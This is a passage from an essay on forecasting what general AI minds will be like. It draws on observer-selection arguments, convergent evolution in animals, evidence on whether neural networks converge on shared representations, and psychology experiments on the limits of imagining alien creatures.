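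Self-indication also doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It favours hypotheses that predict more observers in our situation. We evolved about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and we see no sign of anyone else in our galaxy. If intelligence usually arose quickly, it would be common, but few observers would be in that situation.

A forecaster who adopts self-indication for the origin of intelligence should also accept it elsewhere. Forecasters can easily make the mistake of switching to whichever rule gives the more reasonable-looking answer, because they often choose a rule without stating it.

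### What the timing of evolution adds

With the self-sampling assumption alone, a forecaster needs evidence that observers wouldn't necessarily find. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. If it exists on either 1% or 100% of comparable planets, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the higher figure by 100, because our existence doesn't depend on echolocation. Intelligent animals outside our line of descent and the timing of human evolution also provide this kind of evidence.

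Carter used the timing of our evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with how long a planet stays habitable, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should have appeared early in Earth's habitable period, but we appeared late. Carter inferred that evolution typically needs far more time than planets have, and that we are among the lucky exceptions.

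His argument depends on *hard steps*, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are unlikely to happen within the time available. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's analogy for such steps. Suppose people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. One lock normally takes ten hours and another takes a hundred. The people who succeed spend about the same time on each, on average, because anybody who spent longer ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years. So we can't tell from a success how hard the hard steps were.

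It can, however, limit how many there were. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ, so successes bunch up towards the deadline when n is large. If we arrived 4.4 billion years into a period of 5.5 billion, the share of successful planets that would have finished at least as early is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ:

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as ours |
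| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

So the record fits a few hard steps but not a hundred. In the model, the steps are also spread roughly evenly over time. With five hard steps in 4.4 billion years, the chance that two fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent. The change from an ape's mind to a human one was therefore probably not a long series of lucky accidents.

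*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions the model's basic assumptions, based on how life and the Earth's surface changed together. It concludes that beings like humans were a more predictable outcome than the model implies, though not that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered one effect of this kind. If a step had to wait for a slow process, such as the build-up of oxygen in the air, the limit on the number of hard steps becomes tighter.

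They also mention a case that we couldn't detect from the timing of evolution on Earth. Suppose an early type of nervous system arises quickly on nearly every planet and takes over, but few such types can ever develop into a human-level brain. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, and the few that did would have the same history as ours.

### The cost of repeating evolution

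The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs an estimate of how much computing would repeat the work of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom leave out the billions of years before nervous systems existed, because engineers don't need to reinvent cells. They count neurons instead:

1. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total would be 10^24.
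2. Adding other animals raises it to perhaps 10^25. Humans add little, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer must run 10^9 times faster than life, so it has to do the work of 10^34 neurons running at normal speed.
4. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one. More detailed models cost up to 10,000 times more than that, and coarse models of whole groups of neurons cost up to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

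Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end agrees with these steps, but the steps give a lower end of 10^34, because even the coarsest model needs about one operation per second per neuron. The difference hardly affects their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, reaching 10^31 would take about 100 years and reaching 10^34 about 120.

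Engineers could probably evolve intelligence with much less computation. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude, but they can't tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. On the other hand, their figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be enormous if the simulated world had to be realistic.

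This estimate applies only to evolving intelligence from simple nervous systems, although people sometimes read such estimates as the computing that general AI requires. A brain emulation would copy the result of evolution's search. A language model learns from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped, and such models have become very capable with a tiny fraction of this computing. The estimate is useful as an upper limit, since nobody would choose to use more computing than repeating evolution would take if repeating it were sure to work.

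Even as an upper limit, the estimate depends on Non-hard Intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, one simulated Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it, and no computer could run enough simulations to make success likely. So the estimate can't show that intelligence was easy to evolve, and the argument has to establish that first, using the observer rules and the evolutionary record.

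Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms can succeed, because the computing power it requires is so far out of reach. They think the argument from problem difficulty survives in a weaker form. Self-indication supports it strongly, while self-sampling gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". The evidence against extreme difficulty is clearest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which probably matters most for AI. Neurons could still have arisen by extreme luck, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it possible that they were hard to design in ways that current models miss. That possibility is less worrying now that artificial networks can do so much with units far simpler than neurons.

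### Using the human case in a forecast

None of this shows what a general AI would be like. If anything, evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve slightly supports the idea that general AIs could take varied forms. Shulman and Bostrom define Non-hard Intelligence partly by the existence of many simple algorithms for intelligence, and if there are many, engineers are less likely to find the same one that evolution did. But this is weak evidence, because many different starting points could lead to the same kind of mind.

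A forecaster should ask whether humans are a cause of the predicted system or only an example of intelligence. Humans are a cause of language models, which learn from human text, and of emulated brains, which are copied from human ones. A forecaster can predict that these systems will resemble humans without assuming that humans are typical of intelligent beings. If a system learns with little human data, humans are only a single example, drawn from the intelligences that natural selection produced.

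Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether the first general AI will compete for status. The forecaster gives a 70% probability that it will be a language model and a 30% probability that it will come from a method that uses little human data. If it is a language model, the forecaster thinks it is 60% likely to compete for status, because so many characters in human text do. The table shows the total probability under three views of what the human example implies for the other methods.

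| View of the human example | Chance of the trait with little human data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random draw, with only Narrow and Wide possible | 0.999 | 0.72 |
| One example of a trait, with every share equally likely beforehand | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| No guide to machines | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Mistaking humanity for a random draw adds 0.15 to the forecast here. If the forecaster gives language models a probability of only 0.30, the forecast is 0.88 with the random draw and 0.53 if humans are no guide to machines, so the same mistake adds 0.35. This mistake matters most to people who expect general AI to come from a method that nobody has invented yet, and they also have the least other evidence to correct it.

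## Adding animals and AI systems to the sample

A second example of high intelligence would be far more informative than the first, because the first was bound to resemble us and the second might not. Suppose someone finds a highly intelligent mind with no connection to humans, and it resembles us. The probability of that resemblance is 1 under Narrow, where every high intelligence is like ours, and 0.001 under Wide, where one in a thousand is. The discovery therefore favours Narrow by 1,000 to 1, and a forecaster who began with even odds should be 99.9% sure of Narrow.

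That figure was wrong when it was based on humanity alone, but it is correct here if the two minds are independent, meaning that they are alike only because of the nature of high intelligence.

A common ancestor is the most familiar reason two examples might not be independent. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, give the example of hooves. Many animals have them, but all inherited them from one ancestor, so the number of hooved species shows only that hooves do little harm. Sharks and dolphins evolved a similar body shape from very different ancestors, because both need to move fast through water without wasting energy. This *convergent evolution* is much better evidence that a design works well. Even then the starting point matters. Sharks and dolphins are both vertebrates, and Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar note that invertebrates in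 the same conditions don't develop that shape.

### Apes, crows and octopuses

Apes add the least to the sample. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only about 6 million years ago, so most similarities between their brains and ours were inherited from a common ancestor.

Crows are a better case, because the last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), crows count and use tools, and ravens plan for the future. In the article, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

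Researchers argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited the basis for this from their common ancestor. Mammals rely on the neocortex, a sheet of six layers of neurons on the outside of the brain. Birds have no such sheet, but they have a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that its circuits resemble those of the neocortex and concluded that both came from the common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo's brain and concluded that they evolved separately.

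Three papers in Science in February 2025 addressed the question. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through a circuit of three kinds of neuron. The first kind receives it from a relay deep in the brain, the second combines it, and the third sends the result elsewhere. To find out when each kind forms, the team injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly made cells. In the bird's ridge, the receiving neurons form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before them, and the combining neurons form last. The circuits also start in different regions of the embryo's brain. If both animals had inherited the circuit, they should build it in much the same way, so the team concluded that it evolved separately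 in each.

The parts of the circuit evolved less independently than the circuit itself. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that most excitatory types outside the hippocampal region have diverged. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control a cell's identity, and found strong similarities in inhibitory neurons and in cells that aren't neurons. Birds and mammals seem to have separately evolved similar circuits out of partly shared cell types.

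These experiments don't fully support the headline that intelligence evolved twice. They examined circuits that process sensory information in chickens, mice and geckos, which aren't known for their reasoning. The evidence that crows are clever comes from their behavior. Experts also interpret the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas.

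Octopuses are much more distant relatives, since our last common ancestor with them was something like a flatworm. They solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and escape from aquarium tanks. Each arm has its own cluster of neurons, and the magazine Asterisk describes their thinking as so distributed that people find it hard to imagine. Their intelligence is almost completely independent of ours. Tosches calls it "completely independent", but Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that all nervous systems share an ancient origin, so octopuses, crows and humans could all owe their intelligence to one lucky start.

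### Which traits recur

Tool use occurs in apes, elephants, dolphins, crabs and birds. Alex, an African grey parrot, understood "same" and "different", and honeybees can learn rules about sameness that hold across senses. These abilities don't seem to need a neocortex, a large brain or even a very centralised one.

Social life is a less consistent feature of intelligent animals. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar list primates, crows and their relatives, whales and dolphins, and elephants as groups in which higher intelligence evolved, and note that all are social. One explanation is that animals that must outwit each other get into a race, because the hardest part of their surroundings is rivals that keep getting cleverer. But octopuses mostly live alone, so such a race can't be the only way to become clever.

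A forecaster can put rough numbers on this. In the previous section, one example of a trait raised its expected share among high intelligences from 1/2 to 2/3, if every share was equally likely beforehand. Under the same assumption, when k out of n independent examples have the trait, the expected share is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Treating apes (including us), crows and octopuses as three examples gives 4/5 for tool use, if carrying shells as shields counts, and 3/5 for social life. Counting humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas separately would give five social examples out of six and raise the share for social life to 3/4, but only because one family is counted four times.

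The list of clever animals is itself a biased sample. According to Asterisk, researchers are more likely to work with an animal if they already believe it can do interesting things, and tool use is one of the main things that persuade them. Tool use will therefore be common on the list partly because it helps animals get onto it. This bias affects the figure for social life less, though not everyone would pick the same animals.

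Goal-directed behaviour recurs only weakly. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar observe that many animals act as if they had goals, but predicting what an animal will do usually also requires knowing a lot about its instincts, habits and limits. They guess that pursuing goals consistently takes a lot of information processing and often isn't worth it. This is some evidence against the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system will automatically pursue its goals coherently, but it is weak evidence about AI, because a data centre can do far more processing than an animal that has to find its own food.

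None of these animals has human-level general intelligence. Crows and octopuses solve impressive problems, but they can't learn medicine or farming, and the range of goals they can achieve is far narrower than ours. Animals therefore show how far intelligence has evolved on several separate occasions and which abilities tended to evolve with it, but not what minds at our level are typically like.

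The animal record also doesn't show how hard the last stretch to human-level intelligence was. Shulman gives three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems, there is a hard step between crows or octopuses and us, or the luck lay in the first nervous system. All three predict clever animals in several branches and, on any planet with observers who can ask the question, one species that went further, so the animal record can't distinguish between them.

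### Language models as a second example

Large language models far exceed any animal in mathematics and programming, and Asterisk points out that they share no evolutionary heritage with us. By the standard used for octopuses, they would be the most independent case available. But they learn from human text, and developers then train them to talk in ways people like. A system made this way would probably resemble us even if Wide were true and most possible minds were nothing like ours.

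Suppose the chance of that is 0.8. If the forecaster starts with even odds and finds that a language model does resemble us, the result is:

P(Narrow) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.556

The evidence raises the forecaster's probability from 50% to about 56%. In general, starting from even odds, the updated probability is 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that the second mind would resemble us even if Wide is true. The values of q in the middle three rows below are guesses.

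| Second mind at the human level | Chance of resembling us on Wide (q) | P(Narrow) if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One with no connection to us | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| An AI trained without human text, in settings that people designed | 0.3 | 77% |
| A distant descendant of crows | 0.5 | 67% |
| A language model | 0.8 | 56% |
| Another human | 1 | 50% |

Adding more language models hardly changes the probability of Narrow, which stays near 56%. The models all resemble us because they learned from much the same text, so once one has turned out human-like, the others were very likely to as well. Treating ten of them as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.25 ten times and raise the probability to 90%.

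A language model that didn't resemble us would be stronger evidence than one that did. Taken literally, Narrow allows no exceptions, so one unlike mind would refute it. Suppose instead that Narrow means each high intelligence has a 95% chance of resembling ours. A human-like language model then raises the probability of Narrow only to 54%, while one unlike us lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 20%. Today's models provide both kinds of evidence. Their assistant characters behave in many human-like ways, but hardly any person who could prove a famous conjecture would also claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A forecaster should therefore run the calculation separately for dispositions and for patterns of ability. Language models' abilities already count against Narrow, despite their human training data.

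### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Human data may matter less than this calculation assumes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained in different ways and on different data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Text and photographs are like shadows of one world, and a good enough learner might infer what that world is like. If that is right, any capable AI would share many of our concepts, because we live in that world too.

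A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions, so three matches give 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

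Language models that were better at predicting text agreed better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks also represented images more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves less room for difference.
- A bigger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
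- Networks favour simple solutions, and bigger ones do so more strongly.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) supports the first of these. Networks trained on a single task developed differing representations, and training on several tasks made those representations more similar.

The agreement is small, however. The highest score between language and vision was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

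Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks can score higher even when there is no real similarity, because longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance and deeper networks give researchers more layers from which to pick the best match. They shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then counted only agreement above the scores this produced. The correlation between agreement and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. More capable models therefore agreed more on which items are neighbours, but the trend was much weaker for how far apart the items are.

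You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each model into one network of links with the smallest possible total length, then compared the networks. More capable models had more links in common, even after a correction like that of Gröger and colleagues. The trend faded when the links also had to have similar lengths, which suggests that more capable models converge more on which items are connected than on the distances between them.

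Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, make the most damaging criticism. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same poor neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection wasn't simply too hard a test.

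They also measured 55 newer language models. The most capable recent models didn't continue the upward trend on reasoning tests, though the trend partly held on some of the original language tests. Agreement on broad categories persisted at every collection size. The hypothesis is therefore still plausible for coarse structure, such as cars being more like lorries than like cats, but has little support for finer structure.

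### The world or the human data

Even coarse agreement has more than one possible cause. Huh and colleagues attribute it to the shared world that the data describe, while Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data to produce it. Photographs also depend on us, because people choose what to photograph and upload. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the related point that if a trained network mainly reflects the structure of its data, studying language models may teach us something about ourselves.

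Huh and colleagues' study of colour shows how hard the two causes are to separate. Language models arrange colours much as human perception does, and a method based on which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same layout. Both results depend on human vision, because the people who wrote the text saw with human eyes, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. Bees see ultraviolet and can't see red, so a network trained on pictures from a camera designed for bee vision might arrange colours differently.

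*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) uses the bee to illustrate a third explanation. In biology, an animal's "umwelt" is the part of the world it can sense and act on. The paper argues that systems represent things similarly to the extent that their senses, goals, data and resources overlap, and that there is no single best representation they all approach. Touch, sight and echolocation all detect solid obstacles, so most animals probably represent them. Systems with different needs represent things differently in systematic ways. For example, many image-recognition networks rely on texture, while people rely more on shape.

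If every system is approaching one true model, differences between systems should be errors that shrink as the systems improve. If overlapping constraints explain the agreement, good systems with different constraints should keep differing in orderly ways. Koepke and colleagues' results favour the second prediction. Six language models from different families ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so these orderings weren't noise. But on the full ordering of items, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the level that vision models reach among themselves. Giving the language models longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the whole explanation.

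*Representation biases* (2025) warns that measured similarity between systems may come mainly from the features that are easiest to learn, which can dominate a representation whether or not they matter most to what the system does. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with similar representations still differ in their reasoning. Similar representations are even weaker evidence of similar goals, since a burglar and a locksmith may understand a lock equally well but use that knowledge for different purposes.

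It seems reasonable to expect nearly any general AI that acts in our world to represent solid objects, causes and other agents in some form. Its goals and how finely it divides categories should depend much more on its data and training. The shared world and similarities in data and training probably both contribute to the agreement between today's networks, but no experiment has yet separated their effects for a general system.

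### A system trained without human text

A more independent case would be a general AI that learned from the world through its own actions, without human writing, pictures chosen by people or rewards for pleasing users. Nobody is known to have built one. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and researchers have found some human chess concepts in it, but it only plays board games whose rules people supplied.

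The closest relevant experiments concern *world models*, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained predictors on five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope. They varied the image network that supplied the predictor's input but kept the predictor's design the same. They measured how closely each predictor's representations matched those of a reference model, chosen because it planned well.

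Predictors with two quite different image networks became more similar to the reference over ten passes through the data. After the first pass, the predictors were usually less alike than the image networks feeding them, and their agreement often rose again with further training, so they hadn't simply copied a similarity already in their inputs. Li and colleagues also joined the layers of one trained predictor to those of another through a small adapter, and several of these hybrids could still plan well.

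One predictor didn't converge. Its image network was a ResNet, an older convolutional design that builds up an image from small patches, while the others used transformers, the type of network behind language models. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a network's architecture strongly constrains what it learns. But the ResNet version was also much worse at some tasks, pushing the block successfully 26% of the time compared with 90% for the reference, so it may have learned too little to converge. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show that the world makes all learners converge.

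These predictors are also less independent of people than they look. One of the image networks had learned from captioned pictures, people wrote the simulators, and the predictors all had the same design. The experiment shows that a shared prediction task can make similar networks converge without any text in the task. The systems can do very little, so the experiment doesn't provide a second example of high intelligence.

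If somebody builds a general AI this way, a forecaster should choose q before seeing how it behaves. With the table's value of 0.3, a human-like result would raise the probability of Narrow from 50% to 77%, and a result clearly unlike human behavior would nearly rule Narrow out. A forecaster who chooses q afterwards can easily bias it, because any resemblance to humans can be attributed to something the AI's builders supplied, such as the simulator or the reward.

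## Correcting for the limits of imagination

A forecaster who never thinks of a kind of mind gives it no probability, except through the entry for unknown methods. So a forecast depends partly on how well people can imagine things unlike anything they have met. Psychologists have tested this ability by asking people to invent animals.

### Inventing an animal

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine, draw and describe an animal from another planet. Most of the creatures had matching left and right sides, familiar sense organs such as eyes, and limbs. Professional science-fiction writers described creatures with the same features. Ward called this tendency *structured imagination*, and it persisted when he encouraged people to be as imaginative as they could.

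Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, gave 105 students the task under three conditions. Even students asked to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals kept the symmetry, sense organs and limbs. In a later version with 71 students, 99% of the creatures had at least one standard sense organ, 97% had at least one standard appendage (an arm, leg, wing or fin), and 91% were symmetrical.

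The wording of the task may explain some of this. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, got similar results from 25 students in Japan, with eyes on 88% of the creatures and legs on 72%. But his instructions told them to describe the creature's sense organs and appendages. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects more generally that the materials in such experiments bring familiar examples to mind. The 71 students, however, were given no list of parts and were only asked for an animal from a planet very different from Earth, with its major parts labelled.

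Ward's explanation is that people take the easiest path, which is to recall a particular animal, usually one that comes to mind quickly, and alter it. Of the 71 students, 45 named a particular Earth animal that had influenced them. Their creatures averaged 3.18 on a seven-point scale of originality, compared with 4.34 for the other students'. A separate group of 30 students listed the first twenty animals they could think of, and the animals that came up early and often were generally the ones the first group had used.

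Humans were an exception. Only one of the 30 students who listed animals included humans, but 12 of the 71 who invented a creature based it on a human, more than on any other animal. In another experiment, students gave a creature a more human form when told it was intelligent or emotionally complex than when its traits were left unspecified. In *How to Build a Hybrid*, Shen and Gil (2023) found a similar preference when art and design students drew 356 combinations of two familiar things. The students favoured a human's overall shape over a dog's, and a dog's over that of a car, knife or tree.

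People often start from a familiar answer even after it has been ruled out. In one experiment, 135 students invented tools for intelligent aliens, and about half learned that the aliens had no limbs. Particular Earth tools, such as hammers, were the basis for 64% of the other students' designs and 72% of the designs in this group. Many in this group replaced the handle with a mouthpiece or a harness. A forecaster who predicts AGI by picturing a clever person and then removing the body is doing much the same thing.

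Knowing what to avoid may not be enough either. In *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) ran four experiments in which 332 people invented words. In one, people first learned made-up names for six fruits, and every name had three letters and ended in "d". The experimenters told them not to copy any aspect of the examples, but their own words tended to follow the same patterns, even when they could list the features they were supposed to avoid. Similarly, someone who has read a lot about the dangers of anthropomorphism could easily still imagine AGI as humanlike.

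### Whether abstract thinking helps

People who think abstractly, for example by asking what a living thing on the planet would need instead of recalling an animal, invent more original alien creatures, according to earlier findings summarised in *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026). Other research shows that instructions can encourage this approach. When 203 students invented fruit, 66% of those without special instructions relied on a real fruit. Asking for creativity lowered the figure only to 62%, but telling students not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth lowered it to 48%. *Specificity and Abstraction of Examples* reports that specific and abstract examples have opposite effects on how fixated people become.

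Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen gave Ward's task to ten language models and 100 people. Three other language models scored each creature by counting how many of ten features, such as how it moves, differed in kind from what is usual in Earth animals. Rolling counted as a difference, but having six legs did not. After a plain request to describe a creature on an alien planet, people scored 1.93 out of 10 on average and the models scored between 2.16 and 6.88. This gap may have little to do with imagination. Longer descriptions tend to score higher, paid volunteers have a reason to be brief, and the models were probably trained on Ward's work and decades of science fiction.

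The models' average scores under different instructions are more useful to a forecaster.

| Instruction | Average departures out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| A creature on an alien planet | 4.1 |
| A planet with no light | 4.0 |
| A planet with ten times Earth's gravity | 2.2 |
| A planet with oceans of ammonia | 5.2 |
| As different from any Earth creature as possible | 9.3 |

The last instruction produced creatures almost entirely unlike Earth animals, but a writer can achieve that by reversing every familiar feature without considering whether the creature could live. Specifying strong gravity made the creatures more like Earth animals than the plain request did, perhaps because it suggests low, sturdy bodies with legs. Forecasters should accept results like this, because reasoning from a constraint is supposed to produce a creature that fits it, and sometimes a familiar design does.

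### From animals to minds

Real aliens may well look like the students' drawings. In *What Are Alien Species Like?* (Zeeberg, 2009), Rocco Mancinelli, a scientist who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, says they would probably be symmetrical, solid and able to see. Skeptic's *Family Resemblance* makes a similar case on the grounds that evolution can't produce just any anatomy. The experiments suggest that students would have drawn much the same creatures whether or not aliens look like that. This doesn't show that the drawings are wrong, but it makes them worthless as evidence about aliens.

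If people would picture a power-hungry machine whether or not machines tend to be power-hungry, the ease of picturing one is no evidence that they do. This doesn't affect independent arguments for that tendency, such as Omohundro's economic one.

The experiments apply to minds partly by analogy. The students invented bodies in a short session, and nobody checked whether the results were realistic, whereas forecasters can take years and correct one another. But the habit of starting from the most available example appeared with animals, tools, fruit and made-up words, so it probably extends to minds. It may even be stronger with high intelligence, because there is only one familiar example.

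Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the limits of their imagination. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) recalls that the inventors Tesla, Edison and Marconi all thought they had detected radio signals from Mars. Marconi even thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. The three inventors didn't know that the frequencies they were using can't pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski notes that people always assume aliens will communicate with the technology Earth has at the time. Someone who pictures general AI as today's chatbot with better answers may be making a similar assumption.

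### What it is like to be a bat

Some things may be impossible to imagine however hard people try. In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers bats, which find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. He thinks there is something it is like for a bat to perceive the world this way, but that we can't know what it is. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth learns at most what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

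Yet people know a great deal about what bats do. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so if a moth's echo comes back after 10 milliseconds, the moth is about 343 × 0.010 / 2 = 1.7 metres away. A biologist can use facts like this to work out how far away a bat can detect a moth, and test the answer, without any idea of how the hunt feels to the bat.

Nagel's problem applies in full to whether an AI system has experiences and what they are like, and imagining oneself inside the machine won't settle either question. To predict what the system will do, a forecaster can study its training, behaviour and internal activity from outside, as biologists do with bats. The forecaster may still fail to imagine the right behaviour to look for, but experiments can reveal such an oversight.

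People don't keep these questions apart very well. *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* describes an experiment in which four groups read about a meeting between a human and an alien, then judged how likely it was that the alien had a certain belief and that it felt pain. Participants were more willing to attribute experiences to the alien when it behaved suitably, and more willing still when it also had humanoid features. Similarly, a chatbot's human manner may make its inner life seem easier to imagine than it is, while an equally capable system that controls a power grid may seem to have no inner life.

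### The size of the space of possible minds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader argument against trusting imagination. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* draws all humans as a tiny dot inside a huge space of possible minds. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, he argues, but "AI" covers everything outside the dot, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. When people ask him what AIs will be like, he therefore calls it a trick question.

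Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number about 301 million digits long. A claim that every possible mind has some property therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true.

We should distrust sentences that begin "Any AI would", because the space of possible designs is so large that it probably contains a counterexample. The exceptions are claims that follow from physics or from the definition of a mind. A forecast of the first general AI depends on how likely each design is to be built. Engineers don't pick designs at random, so the size of the space doesn't show that the first general AI will probably be unlike us.

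Suppose a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,048,576 possible designs, and a mind is human-like only if ten particular choices all go the human way. One design in 1,024 qualifies, so engineers who tossed a coin for each choice would build a human-like mind about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose their method, such as training on human text, makes each of the ten choices go the human way 95% of the time. If the choices are independent, the engineers will build a human-like mind about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Adding a billion more choices that have no effect on human-likeness would make the number of possible designs unimaginably larger but leave both percentages the same.

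A method can also make human-like choices less likely. If each of the ten choices went the human way only 5% of the time, the chance of a human-like mind would be about one in ten trillion, far below the coin-tossing figure. So the reply to the argument from size doesn't show that AI will resemble us. Engineers also make few of a language model's design choices directly, so the odds depend on which designs the training tends to produce.

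Yudkowsky and Arbital claim less than people sometimes attribute to them. Arbital allows that we can think about properties that most designs might have, and suggests that if we dislike a property that usually holds, we may be able to find a special design without it. That is encouraging for people who want to build safe systems, but Sloman's point about frogs and giraffes applies, since a design can exist in the space and engineers may still be unable to reach it from where they start. Yudkowsky advises working out what a mind will do from its particular makeup.

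### Calling AI "alien"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to the Russian news report *«Довольно страшно»* (Life.ru), he later told ABC News that creating superintelligence could fairly be compared to summoning an alien species. He found it frightening to think about a mind that people don't fully understand.

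The comparison helps counter the habit of assuming that machines have human motives. It also explains why someone might worry without having a particular disaster in mind, since caution makes sense when a capable stranger arrives and nobody knows what it wants.

But the comparison with aliens leaves out that people make these systems and choose what they learn from, which is mostly human writing. Developers can also run the same system thousands of times, change one thing and run it again, and examine its internal activity, even if they can't fully explain what they find. Djorgovski, who calls AI "effectively an alien intelligence", hopes that it will give us insight into extraterrestrial ones, but a system trained on human text is less likely to do so.

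The word "species" is also misleading because it suggests one population with a shared nature. Arbital warns against picturing AIs this way, as a strange tribe across the river whose customs we could ask about.

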